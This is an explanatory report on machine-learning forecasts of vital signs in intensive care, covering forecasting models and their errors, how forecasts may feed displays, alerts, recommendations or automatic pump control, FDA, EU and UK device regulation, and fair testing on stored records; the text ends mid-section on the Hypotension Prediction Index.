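# Safety requirements for forecasts of vital signs in intensive care before they guide treatment

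## Forecasts, alerts and treatment recommendations in intensive care

A hospital's intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. A monitor beside each bed tracks the patient's vital signs, chiefly heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen saturation (SpO2). Nurses and doctors adjust drugs, fluids and breathing support as these numbers change. Researchers have trained machine-learning models on past patients' records to forecast the same numbers. A forecast here is a prediction of a vital sign's future value, or of the chance of an event, for one patient over a stated time. Its horizon is how far ahead the prediction extends, usually minutes to hours.

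Forecasts of vital signs can give staff extra time. If they know at noon that a patient's blood pressure will probably be too low at one o'clock, they can look for bleeding, check the drug pumps or start treatment early. But if the forecast is wrong, they may give drugs with harmful side effects to treat a fall in blood pressure that was never going to happen.

### What the monitors record and what treatment changes

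Mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure over a heartbeat, is the most important blood pressure figure here. It is measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Many ICU patients have an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that measures MAP continuously. Hypotension, or low blood pressure, is common and usually means a MAP below 65 mmHg. MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026), in *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, followed 66 patients in Edinburgh minute by minute for up to three days. Fifty-five (83%) had at least one spell of five minutes or more below the target their doctors had set.

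The permanent record holds much less than the monitor displays. *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density* (Mikkelsen, 2026) counted heart rate entries over patients' first 24 hours in two large American research databases, MIMIC-IV (one Boston hospital) and eICU (208 hospitals). Nurses charted about one value an hour, while the eICU monitor feed, which stores one value every five minutes, held about 284 a day. Even hourly charting is frequent compared with an ordinary ward, where nurses in *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring* took readings every 1 to 12 hours.

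Sparse records miss short events. In *EHR Sampling Interval Bias Detection and Burden of Blood Pressure Excursions*, Shah, Sanford and colleagues (2026) took MAP readings at five-second intervals from 78 children on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart or lungs, and counted 13,936 three-minute episodes of low pressure. When they kept only one value per 15 minutes, the count fell to 3,803. Children on ECMO are an extreme group, but any model trained on sparse records has few examples of the brief drops that staff would most like to foresee.

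Several treatments move these numbers within minutes:

- Vasopressors, of which norepinephrine is the usual first choice, tighten the blood vessels and so raise blood pressure. In anaesthetised pigs, Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, raised MAP by more than 15 mmHg with norepinephrine in a little over two minutes on average.
- Fluids given into a vein increase the amount of blood returning to the heart. As *The time course of fluid responsiveness* explains, a rapid infusion acts at once, and then the body's reflexes and leakage out of the vessels weaken the effect.
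- A ventilator, the machine that breathes for the patient, changes oxygen saturation and breathing rate directly. The pressure it puts on the chest can also lower blood pressure.
- Sedatives slow breathing and lower blood pressure. The stronger doses of general anaesthesia make the effect plain: in *Continuous versus bolus norepinephrine administration to treat hypotension after induction*, between 69% and 82% of surgical patients had a MAP below 65 within 15 minutes, although all of them were in a trial of norepinephrine to counter it.

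Vasopressors raise blood pressure but can injure the heart and reduce blood flow to other tissues, and too much fluid overloads the circulation. *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine* describes the OPTPRESS trial, in which doctors aimed for a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of either 80–85 or 65–70 mmHg in patients aged 65 or older. After 90 days, 39.3% of the higher-target group had died, against 28.6% of the lower-target group. The investigators stopped the trial early, which tends to exaggerate a difference, but the result does not support raising blood pressure as a precaution.

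### From past hours to future values

*Simultaneous forecasting of vital sign trajectories in the ICU* (He and Chiang, 2025) describes TFT-multi, a model that forecasts several vital signs at once. It extends the temporal fusion transformer (TFT), a neural network design that combines fixed facts about a case with measurements that change over time. He and Chiang divided each patient's record into 15-minute intervals, averaged the readings within each interval, and filled gaps with the last available value. The model uses 75 intervals (18.75 hours) of data to forecast the next 25 (6.25 hours). Its inputs are past vital signs, 21 laboratory results, 72 existing illnesses, basic facts such as age, and a yes-or-no marker for whether the patient was receiving any vasopressor.

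For each future grid point and each of five vital signs, the model produces three numbers: a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile. Training gets them by penalising errors unevenly. For a true value *y*, a forecast *ŷ* and a percentile *q* written as a fraction, the penalty is

*q* × max(0, *y* − *ŷ*) + (1 − *q*) × max(0, *ŷ* − *y*).

When *q* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 if the true MAP is 10 mmHg above the forecast and 1 if it is 10 mmHg below. Training therefore pushes this line up until about nine in ten true values fall below it. At *q* = 0.5, errors of equal size in either direction carry the same penalty, and the line settles near the middle of the true values. Only real measurements count towards the penalty, so matching values that He and Chiang had filled in does not reduce it.

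Researchers developed TFT-multi on data from 9,638 MIMIC-IV patients, holding back a fifth for testing, and then ran it on data from 35,286 patients at another medical centre.

*OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same network design but forecasts vital signs over a shorter horizon, using 12 hours of history on a 10-minute grid to predict the next 2 hours. Xu and colleagues trained it on a MIMIC-IV cohort of 13,277 admissions and tested it on held-back patients and two outside groups, 4,188 admissions from the older MIMIC-III database and 23,238 from eICU. All the patients had sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), acute lung injury or acute kidney injury, so the results may not carry over to the average ICU patient. Most stretches of an ICU record are stable, and a model can score well by predicting that they will stay that way, so Xu and colleagues made half of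 the training examples volatile ones. Without that step, the average MAP error rose from 5.05 to 6.92 mmHg.

The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and truth in either direction.

| Vital sign | TFT-multi, test patients | TFT-multi, second centre | OmniTFT, test patients | OmniTFT, MIMIC-III | OmniTFT, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (mmHg) | 7.4 | 6.2 | 5.05 | 6.47 | 4.98 |
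| Heart rate (beats/min) | 9.0 | 7.2 | 4.12 | 6.29 | 6.65 |
| SpO2 (percentage points) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 2.15 |
| Breathing rate (breaths/min) | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.72 | 2.75 | 2.28 |

The two models' columns are not directly comparable, because forecasting six hours ahead is harder than forecasting two hours ahead and the patients differ. Comparisons within each paper are more informative. Xu and colleagues tested the general-purpose forecaster TimesFM 3.0 on the same patients as OmniTFT, without training it on ICU data. Its MAP error was 5.30 mmHg, only about 0.25 mmHg worse than OmniTFT's. At He and Chiang's second centre, a simple linear model had an error of 6.5, compared with 6.2 for TFT-multi.

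An average error of 5 mmHg also matters near a threshold of 65 mmHg, because a patient with a forecast of 67 may well turn out to be at 62. The average hides larger errors when blood pressure changes abruptly, which is when accuracy matters most. Nie, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN*, built a six-hour forecaster for six vital signs and found that its central forecast drifted back towards the mean during these changes.

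### A number, a range and a probability

A model can express a forecast in three forms. A point forecast is a single value, such as "MAP 62 mmHg in one hour". A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. An event probability is the chance that a specified event will happen within the horizon, such as MAP falling below 65 mmHg at any time in the next hour.

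Most published work gives only point forecasts. Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025) note that almost all studies of vital sign forecasting report only the size of the errors. A clinician then cannot tell whether an abnormal forecast is a real warning or noise in the model. Their paper, *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, defines an interval by the smallest margin ε such that the true value lies within ε of the forecast with probability 1 − α, where α is the tolerated failure rate, typically 0.05. Models obtain the margin in different ways, for instance from percentiles like those of TFT-multi or from their own past errors.

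Suppose a patient's MAP is 70, the target is 65, and a model forecasts 62 in an hour. Without an interval, the forecast looks certain, and the natural response is to start a vasopressor or increase the dose. If the 95% interval is 50 to 74 and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that MAP will be below 65 at that moment is about 69%. There is roughly a one in eight chance that it will be below 55, which would be an emergency, and a nearly one in three chance that it will be at 65 or above and need no treatment. The sensible response is then to go to the bedside, check that the arterial line is reading properly, look for a cause, have the drug ready and measure again soon. If the interval were 60 to 64, the same forecast would mean near-certain but mild hypotension, and a small early dose might be reasonable.

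The chance of trouble depends as much on the patient as on the forecast interval. According to *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation*, the 2026 international sepsis guidelines suggest a target of 60–65 for adults aged 65 and older. If the doctors in the example will accept anything above 60 for this patient, the chance of trouble drops from 69% to about 37%, even though the forecast is the same.

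All of these figures describe one moment an hour away. The chance of falling below 65 at some point during the hour is higher, and it cannot be calculated from an interval for a single moment. Nie and colleagues estimate it by drawing many possible futures from the model, 32 by default, and counting the share in which the vital sign leaves its safe range. If 8 of the 32 do, the event probability is 25%. This estimate depends on the quality of the sampled futures, and a good interval does not guarantee a good event probability. Their 95% intervals contained 95.8% of the true values. But when they used the same sampled futures to predict a deterioration event marked in the database, with alerts allowed on 5% of time windows, they identified 10% of the windows that preceded an event, compared with 20% for plain logistic regression trained directly on the event.

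### Four uses of a forecast

What a wrong forecast can do depends on what the hospital connects it to.

The mildest use of a forecast is to display it on the monitor as a line and shaded band that continue the trace. The clinician decides whether to look at it and what to do. A wrong forecast can still cause harm by misleading the clinician. A flat, reassuring line can delay a visit to a patient who is about to deteriorate, and an alarming one can prompt a needless test or dose. The current measurements stay on the screen, so the clinician has a chance to notice the error.

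Whoever sets an alert's threshold decides in advance, for every patient, when the clinician should pay attention. The clinician still chooses what to do. A missed event does harm if staff have come to rely on the alert, and false alerts do harm when there are many of them. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* cites false alarm rates above 85% in many ICUs for ordinary alarms that sound when a vital sign crosses a fixed limit, and staff who hear them all day respond more slowly to the real ones. Forecasting does not necessarily help. In the test by Nie and colleagues, only about 1% of windows preceded an event, so their figures imply that roughly one alert in fifty would have been right. They judged the score unfit for deployment, naming false reassurance and alert fatigue as plausible harms.

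A treatment recommendation names an intervention or dose for a particular patient. The clinician can refuse it, but people tend to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. A recommendation also requires knowing how the patient would respond if the treatment changed, which Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, distinguish from predicting where the patient is heading. A clinician cannot tell from a forecast mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg alone whether the patient is bleeding and needs fluid or blood, or has dilated blood vessels and needs a vasopressor, and the wrong choice can make the patient worse.

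He and Chiang made an early attempt at the second question. They trained another version of TFT-multi that takes the vasopressor schedule for the coming hours as an input, and compared its forecasts under two schedules, one with the drug running throughout and one with no drug. Forecast pressure was higher with the drug, as it should be. But the average error against the measured pressure was 7.44 mmHg with the true schedule, 7.47 with the drug always on and 7.46 with it always off. Because the model forecasts almost equally well whatever schedule it receives, it is a poor basis for choosing one. Li and colleagues tested the question more strictly, using simulated drug effects of known size, and concluded that predicting an individual's response remains unproven.

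The last use is to let the software adjust treatment within limits that people have set. Clinicians supervise and can step in, but no one approves each change. The argument for this is that people are slow to get treatment to its target. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which ICU nurses, following detailed instructions for norepinephrine, took a median of 32 minutes to reach their blood pressure goals. Their own controller sets the pump from the current gap between MAP and target, the accumulated gap and the speed of change. It does not use a forecast. In pigs undergoing surgery, it kept MAP within 5 mmHg of the target 57% of the time with norepinephrine, and pressure never settled in that range. Errors in automatic adjustment reach the patient directly. For example, drawing blood through an arterial line or flushing it can produce a false pressure reading for a minute or so. A nurse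 at the bedside knows to ignore the reading, but a pump connected to the signal may change the dose.

The central question is what evidence would justify moving a model from displaying forecasts to triggering alarms, then to recommending a specific drug and dose, and finally to controlling the pump. He and Chiang tested TFT-multi only on stored records, and Xu and colleagues did the same with OmniTFT. Xu and colleagues warn that their model's uncertainty bands should not be assumed to be calibrated for every vital sign and hospital, and they call for local recalibration and prospective testing before clinical use. Low average error on stored records is a reason to try displaying a forecast, but it doesn't show how many alerts would be false on a working ward or whether acting on the true ones would help patients.

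## Defining the intended use and the legal category

Regulators classify software by what its maker says it is for, so the first safety document for a forecasting model is its intended-use statement. The statement specifies the patients, the users, the predicted event, how far ahead the model predicts, what staff may do in response and which uses the maker rules out. These choices determine whether device law applies, which class the product falls into and what evidence the maker must produce.

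### Writing the statement

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) is a useful example of a defined intended use. Edwards Lifesciences' software computes this commercial score, which ranges from 0 to 100, from the arterial pressure waveform. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in March 2018, and Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software* reproduces the agency's decision summary. The score is meant to predict a mean arterial pressure (MAP) below 65 mmHg for at least one minute in operating room patients who already have advanced monitoring of blood pressure and flow. It is "for reference only", and clinicians should not base a treatment decision on it alone.

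The device description includes the 15-minute horizon, and the labelling gives the permitted response for each range of scores. When the score is 85 or below, staff keep monitoring the patient, and the labelling includes a warning that a low score does not rule out hypotension in the next 5 to 15 minutes. When the score is above 85, an alarm sounds and staff check the patient's other values for a cause.

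For a model like those in the previous section, which forecasts MAP over the next hour, a statement might read:

> This software forecasts mean arterial pressure (MAP) for adults in intensive care who have a working arterial line. Trained ICU doctors and nurses use it. Every five minutes it shows the forecast MAP for the next 60 minutes with a 95% prediction interval, and the probability that MAP will fall below the patient's target for at least one minute. When that probability passes 40%, staff go to the bedside, check the line and look for a cause. Staff do not use it to choose or dose a drug or fluid, to check the patient less often when the forecast looks normal, or to control a pump. It is not for children or for patients on an intra-aortic balloon pump.

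The 40% is a placeholder, but each of the other details commits the maker to something. "Adults in intensive care" determines whose data the validation must include. The balloon pump, a device that inflates inside the main artery to help the heart, is on the list because FDA's summary for HPI lists it among the causes of inaccurate readings. The ban on fewer checks addresses the risk of false reassurance, which a ban on treatment decisions would not cover.

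Small edits to the intended-use statement can move the product into another legal category. If the maker deletes the ban on choosing a drug or fluid and adds a suggested dose, the software becomes one that recommends treatment. Deleting the ban on controlling a pump could allow the software to adjust the pump automatically.

### The four US criteria for exemption

Congress took some decision support software out of device law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption applies only to software that meets all four of these criteria:

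1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system".
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
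4. It allows that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets them. It replaced a version issued on 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. The guidance does not bind the agency or companies, but developers can learn from it what to expect.

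Software that analyses continuous vital signs fails the first criterion. FDA counts equipment as a signal acquisition system if it measures something in, on or outside the body for a medical purpose, often as a continuous stream. The agency defines a "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, and software that interprets the clinical meaning of a pattern is analysing it. By contrast, routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern, and a single blood pressure reading counts as medical information.

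FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and a continuous stream, and gives examples along it. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate readings fails the first criterion, even when the readings come from the health record. Software that analyses several troponin results (a blood marker of heart damage) over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack also fails it. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure meets the first criterion but fails the later ones.

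A developer cannot avoid device law by using the values that nurses chart instead of the monitor feed. Mikkelsen found hourly charting, which matches the frequency in FDA's example, and TFT-multi and OmniTFT use even shorter intervals.

The second criterion largely repeats the first, because FDA does not treat patterns and images as "medical information". The relevance of other inputs to patient care must rest on well-understood and accepted sources.

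Software meets the third criterion if it gives a list of options, ranked or not, but not if it gives a single specific diagnosis, treatment or instruction. Under the 2026 guidance, however, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA's Aneesh Deoras said at a public briefing in March 2026 that this policy of enforcement discretion also covers a single risk score where one score is clinically appropriate (transcript in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

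Until January 2026, FDA counted time-critical use against software under the third criterion. It now considers this factor only under the fourth. The agency reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. In the 29 January reissue, FDA deleted remnants of the old wording.

Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being a device, so an urgent alarm is a device either way. The move matters because enforcement discretion covers only software that fails the third criterion alone. Under the current reading, a maker cannot use that policy for software that gives a single urgent instruction.

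FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. The agency cites only the third and fourth criteria for this example, so a sepsis alarm that uses only laboratory results and notes is still a device.

In one mortality example, software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning before the operation, can benefit from enforcement discretion. In the other, software that predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time physiological measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, remains a device. In their slides for the March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) attribute the device classification to the fourth criterion. The software also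 seems to fail the first criterion, because it uses near real-time measurements.

Neither a short forecast horizon nor use in an ICU determines by itself whether a forecast is a device function. FDA treats a prediction of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device function, but Deoras said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion. Deoras's answers suggest that slower scores, built from occasional test results, could still meet the criterion when they give doctors time to consider the reasons behind them.

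They leave almost no room for a forecast of MAP over the next hour. Such a forecast depends on analysing a pattern, and it is useful only if staff respond within the hour. Removing the alert but keeping the display would not change this, because drawing the forecast line still requires analysing the pattern. A separate exemption covers software that only stores or displays measured results.

### Two device classes compared

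US law sorts medical devices into three classes. A new type of device starts in class III, the strictest, which requires premarket approval. Its maker can ask FDA to place it in a lower class through a "De Novo" classification. For class II, FDA usually writes "special controls", which are requirements that every device of that type must meet. Later makers can then use the shorter 510(k) route by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If FDA agrees, it "clears" the product.

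Both relevant FDA device classes originated with Edwards Lifesciences products. The company's Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) led to the "adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator" class (21 CFR 870.2210), which the FDA published in *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022). Its Assisted Fluid Management software led to the "adjunctive open loop fluid therapy recommender" class (21 CFR 870.5600), which the FDA authorised in November 2020 and published in the Federal Register (2024). "Open loop" means that a person acts on the output and the software has no direct link to a pump.

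| Requirement | Predictive indicator (870.2210) | Fluid therapy recommender (870.5600) |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Future cardiovascular status or events | The patient's estimated response to fluid |
| Stated role | Adjunctive; "not intended to independently direct therapy" | The same wording |
| Clinical evidence | An assessment of clinical data representative of the intended patients | Clinical performance testing under anticipated conditions of use, in representative patients |
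| What the evidence must relate | The output and the predicted event or status | Recommendations, therapeutic actions and the predicted event or status |
| Consistency | Of the output, across expected data sources and quality | Of the recommendation, across the same range and for the intended users |
| Accuracy figures | Sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive value | No named measures |
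| Timing | Expected time to the event, also on the label | Expected frequency of recommendations, on the label |
| Sensors | Expected effect of the hardware; data quality checks | Measured accuracy and performance; data quality checks |
| Errors by users | Measures that limit their effect | The same, plus tests of how far varied inputs change the recommendation |
| Algorithm | Verification, and validation on independent data | The same, with explicit non-clinical and clinical validation |
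| Usability | Assessment of the risk that users misread the output | Assessment, with no particular risk named |
| Safeguard against a specific harm | None | Protection against fluid overload, with its limits on the label |

The most important extra requirement for software that recommends treatment is to link each recommendation to what staff did and whether the predicted event followed. Suppose the software recommends 250 ml of fluid because it predicts that the heart will then pump more blood. The doctor may give 250 ml, give 500 ml, start a vasopressor or do nothing. Only giving 250 ml tests the prediction. If a study records the recommendation and the later blood flow but not what staff did in between, readers cannot tell whether the prediction was wrong or the recommendation was not followed.

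An indicator does not have to meet this requirement, because its maker must show only how its output correlates with the event. That is reasonable for an alert that sends someone to the bedside. Correlation alone would be a poor basis for recommending treatment, because even TFT-multi, whose forecasts barely change when the vasopressor schedule changes, could pass that test.

The evidence required also differs. A maker can assess an indicator on stored records, as Edwards did with HPI, but the recommender needs testing under "anticipated conditions of use". That phrase suggests testing by clinicians on patients, although the order does not prescribe a trial design or require proof that patients do better. A correct prediction is not proof of benefit, because fluid can increase blood flow as predicted in a patient who did not need it.

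The definitions of both device classes include the same statement that the device does not independently direct therapy, so that statement can't be used to distinguish a forecast from a recommendation. It leaves the final decision with the clinician, which lowers the agency's estimate of the device's risk. For the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), FDA's reviewers judged that a software fault would probably cause no more than minor injury, because staff could still see the other vital signs.

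This judgement holds only if staff look at the other signs. The FDA relied on a simulated-use test of whether 15 clinicians understood that they should consider other measurements after a high score. At least 12 of the 15 (80%) agreed or strongly agreed with each item. A test of this size can find a confusing screen, but it gives little idea of how tired staff respond after many alarms.

Neither set of special controls requires a developer to report prediction intervals, their coverage or the calibration of predicted probabilities. Sensitivity and predictive value describe alerts at a chosen threshold, so a company could report all four required figures for a forecast whose 95% intervals contain the true value 70% of the time. The agency's reviewers can ask for more in a particular case, but a developer who wants to show intervals at the bedside should test them even if the reviewers don't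 ask.

Software that recommends a vasopressor dose also does not clearly fit either of the two classes, because the definition of the recommender covers only response to fluid therapy. Its maker would need a new De Novo classification or premarket approval unless it found another suitable class.

### Products in these classes

HPI's intended use has widened since 2018. FDA (2023) cleared a version for surgical and non-surgical patients in critical care, with a hypotension threshold that clinicians can set between 55 and 85 mmHg. The adjustable threshold suits patients whose doctors accept a lower pressure. Edwards left the core algorithm unchanged and supported the new thresholds and uses with clinical data and another usability study.

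The Hypertension Prediction Index, cleared in May 2025, predicts a MAP above 115 mmHg for at least one minute, or a rise of more than 20% when MAP is already above 95 mmHg (FDA, 2025). Users cannot change its alarm threshold of 85. Edwards named the Hypotension Prediction Index as the equivalent product and tested the new algorithm on past patients' data. FDA accepted the comparison, so a product that predicts a new event can enter the class without a new De Novo review.

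Some products under the same regulation predict events hours ahead. FDA gives these "medium-term" indicators their own product code, QNL. It first cleared CLEWICU, from the Israeli company CLEW Medical, as a medium-term indicator in January 2021. CLEWICU uses data from health records and monitors to estimate the likelihood that a patient will become unstable enough to need a vasopressor or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. A second output identifies patients at low risk. Both outputs look eight hours ahead. RegDataLab's *QNL — Medium-Term Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator Class II* also lists AgileMD's eCARTv5 under this code.

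FDA (2024) extended CLEWICU's intended use from ICUs to all hospital critical care areas, including emergency resuscitation and surgical recovery. The company argued that staff in these areas have similar training and that installation would be the same. This argument supports the claim about users but doesn't show that the model works equally well on emergency patients. Both validation data sets in the public summary came from intensive care.

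The minimum performance that CLEW and FDA agreed on is also modest. The instability alert must detect 60% of events, and only one alert in ten has to be right. This may be acceptable for an alert that prompts a quick look at the patient, but it would be dangerous as a reason to start a drug. The low-risk label needs separate care because it may lead staff to watch the patient less, which a ban on treatment decisions doesn't cover.

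| Product | Predicted event | Horizon | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI (2018; wider use in 2023) | MAP below 65 mmHg, or another chosen threshold, for one minute | 15 minutes | 870.2210 |
| Hypertension Prediction Index (2025) | MAP above 115 mmHg for one minute, or a rise of more than 20% from above 95 | Tested with a 15-minute window | 870.2210 |
| CLEWICU (2021; wider use in 2024) | Instability that requires drug support | 8 hours | 870.2210, medium-term |
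| Assisted Fluid Management (2020) | Response to fluid | After a fluid dose | 870.5600 |

Bayesian Health's sepsis software belongs in a different legal category because it flags a disease and does not forecast a vital sign. FDA (2026) cleared it on 30 April 2026 under 21 CFR 880.6316, a regulation for software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis. The company had applied almost 14 months earlier, on 6 March 2025, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Devices of this type may sound alarms, but the definition reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* excludes monitoring how patients respond to sepsis treatment.

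CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that the company describes its product as the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The FDA cleared it based on its equivalence to a device already on the market. The clearance is not evidence that the model could forecast blood pressure or guide vasopressors, and using it for either purpose would fall outside its intended use.

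### Has the United States loosened its rules too far?

Before 2026, critics mainly complained that FDA regulated too much. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and held back new software. The revised version drew less protest, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, although the agency issued it without first publishing a draft for comment.

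Lawyers differ on how much has changed. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, consider the treatment of single recommendations the most consequential revision. Sheppard Mullin, in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), sees a significant shift and notes that FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January. A commentary in the National Law Review stresses that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings, so developers of useful tools still risk having to treat them as devices.

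The argument that the agency has gone too far in allowing software to be sold without review is strongest for software meant for less urgent decisions. A maker can decide for itself that only one recommendation is appropriate and that the decision is not urgent, then sell the product with no prior review. But doctors may not use it as the maker intended. An ICU score meant for a morning discussion can become an urgent alarm if the hospital sends it to a nurse's phone.

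The 2026 changes loosen very little for forecasts over minutes or hours, because these products still fail the first and fourth criteria. The clearances of HPI and its hypertension counterpart suggest that the evidence needed for an indicator is manageable, since much of it can come from stored records. Some developers will still find the cost and delay of clearance excessive for a tool that only displays a forecast, and the sepsis review shows that the delay can be long. The greater weakness in US oversight is that class II omits some requirements, chiefly for calibrated uncertainty and, as a later section explains, for proof that acting on the output helps patients.

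### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law has no counterpart to the US exemption for recommendations that a doctor can review. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if they could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs is in class IIb if changes in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger.

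A blood pressure forecast for ICU patients belongs in class IIb at least. There is a strong case for putting software that specifies a vasopressor dose in class III, because a wrong dose can kill. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before sale.

That assessment also brings in the EU's AI Act, which treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body. The Act then adds several duties:

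- **Risk management.** The maker must identify and reduce risks throughout the product's life, including those from foreseeable misuse.
- **Accuracy.** The system must perform at an appropriate and consistent level, and the instructions must state its accuracy and how the maker measured it.
- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

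Hospitals also have a duty to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. For a forecasting tool, this means that someone on each shift must be able to recognise an unreliable forecast and switch the tool off.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, including medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime. For the stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for hiring, the duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

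The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software with a medical purpose, including AI, as a medical device. In Great Britain it applies regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU rules, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care, and its AI Airlock programme lets companies test difficult regulatory questions with the agency. A developer of ICU forecasts in Britain therefore works under the existing device rules, but also has to plan for the stricter software classes that the MHRA has long planned.

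## Testing accuracy on stored patient records

Makers of predictive indicators in the US can draw much of their evidence from stored records, so how researchers run the test matters a great deal. They withhold some patients' records from training, replay them as if they were arriving live, and compare each forecast with what the monitor later recorded. A poor choice of patients, time points or comparison can make a mediocre forecast look excellent, as the long dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) shows.

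### Setting up a fair test

One patient's record yields many overlapping forecasts, and one hour usually looks much like the next. If some of a patient's hours are used for training and others for testing, the model is tested on a patient it was trained on, and its measured error will be too low. Researchers therefore keep all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split. Nie and colleagues did this for their model, PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN. They also used only the training patients to calculate the scaling constants and the default values for filling gaps.

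When researchers split patients at random, the training and test groups both include old and new medical practice. Hinrichs, Roeschl and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term vital parameter forecasting in the intensive care unit*, compared nine forecasting methods on patients recovering from heart and chest surgery at a German centre between 2012 and 2022. They assigned patients to training and testing at random, so both groups span the same ten years. To learn how a model will perform next year, researchers need to train it on earlier years and test it on later ones.

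Tests also need data from a hospital whose records were not used to train the model. Hinrichs and colleagues used 7,477 American patients from the eICU database, where about 21% of blood pressure values were missing, compared with at most about 3% at the German centre. The same neural network had the lowest overall error in both places, which is better evidence than either result alone.

Each forecast may use only data the system would have had when the forecast was made. Violations are easy to miss. If a blood sample taken at 10:00 produces a result at 11:15, a forecast made at 10:30 must not use that result. Hinrichs and colleagues had to reduce one-minute readings to one value every five minutes. They took the median of the current reading and the four before it, because a median centred on noon, for example, would have included readings from 12:01 and 12:02.

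The test set should also keep events as rare as they are on the ward. Sensitivity is the share of events that an alert catches, and specificity is the share of uneventful moments at which it stays silent. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of moments that precede an event, the positive predictive value (PPV), or share of alerts that prove right, is

PPV = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)).

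An alert with a sensitivity and specificity of 92% has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 92% if researchers build a test set in which half the moments precede an event. The same alert has a PPV of 38% if events follow 5% of moments, and 10% if they follow 1%.

Finally, the model has to beat a simple baseline. For a forecast of values, this is usually the assumption that the next value will equal the last one. In tests by Hinrichs and colleagues, two established statistical methods, exponential smoothing and the Theta method, did much worse than this baseline at 60 and 120 minutes, probably because they extended recent trends, whereas ICU staff intervene to stop worrying ones. The neural networks consistently beat the baseline, but only slightly at five minutes and by more at longer horizons.

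Over several hours, it is easy to beat a rule that simply repeats the last value. PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN's average error, scaled so that different vital signs can be combined, was 0.377, about 17% lower than the last-value rule's 0.452. A plain linear model scored 0.380, achieving nearly all of that improvement without the complex design, and an older neural network did very slightly better than either.

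For an alert about low blood pressure, the natural comparison is an ordinary monitor alarm set a little above 65 mmHg. The developers of the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) didn't report that comparison when they introduced the index.

### How the developers chose HPI's events

Feras Hatib of Edwards Lifesciences and colleagues published HPI in 2018. They started with 3,022 features of the arterial pressure waveform, combined them into more than 2.6 million, and kept 23. The score comes from a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They trained it on data from 1,334 surgical and ICU patients.

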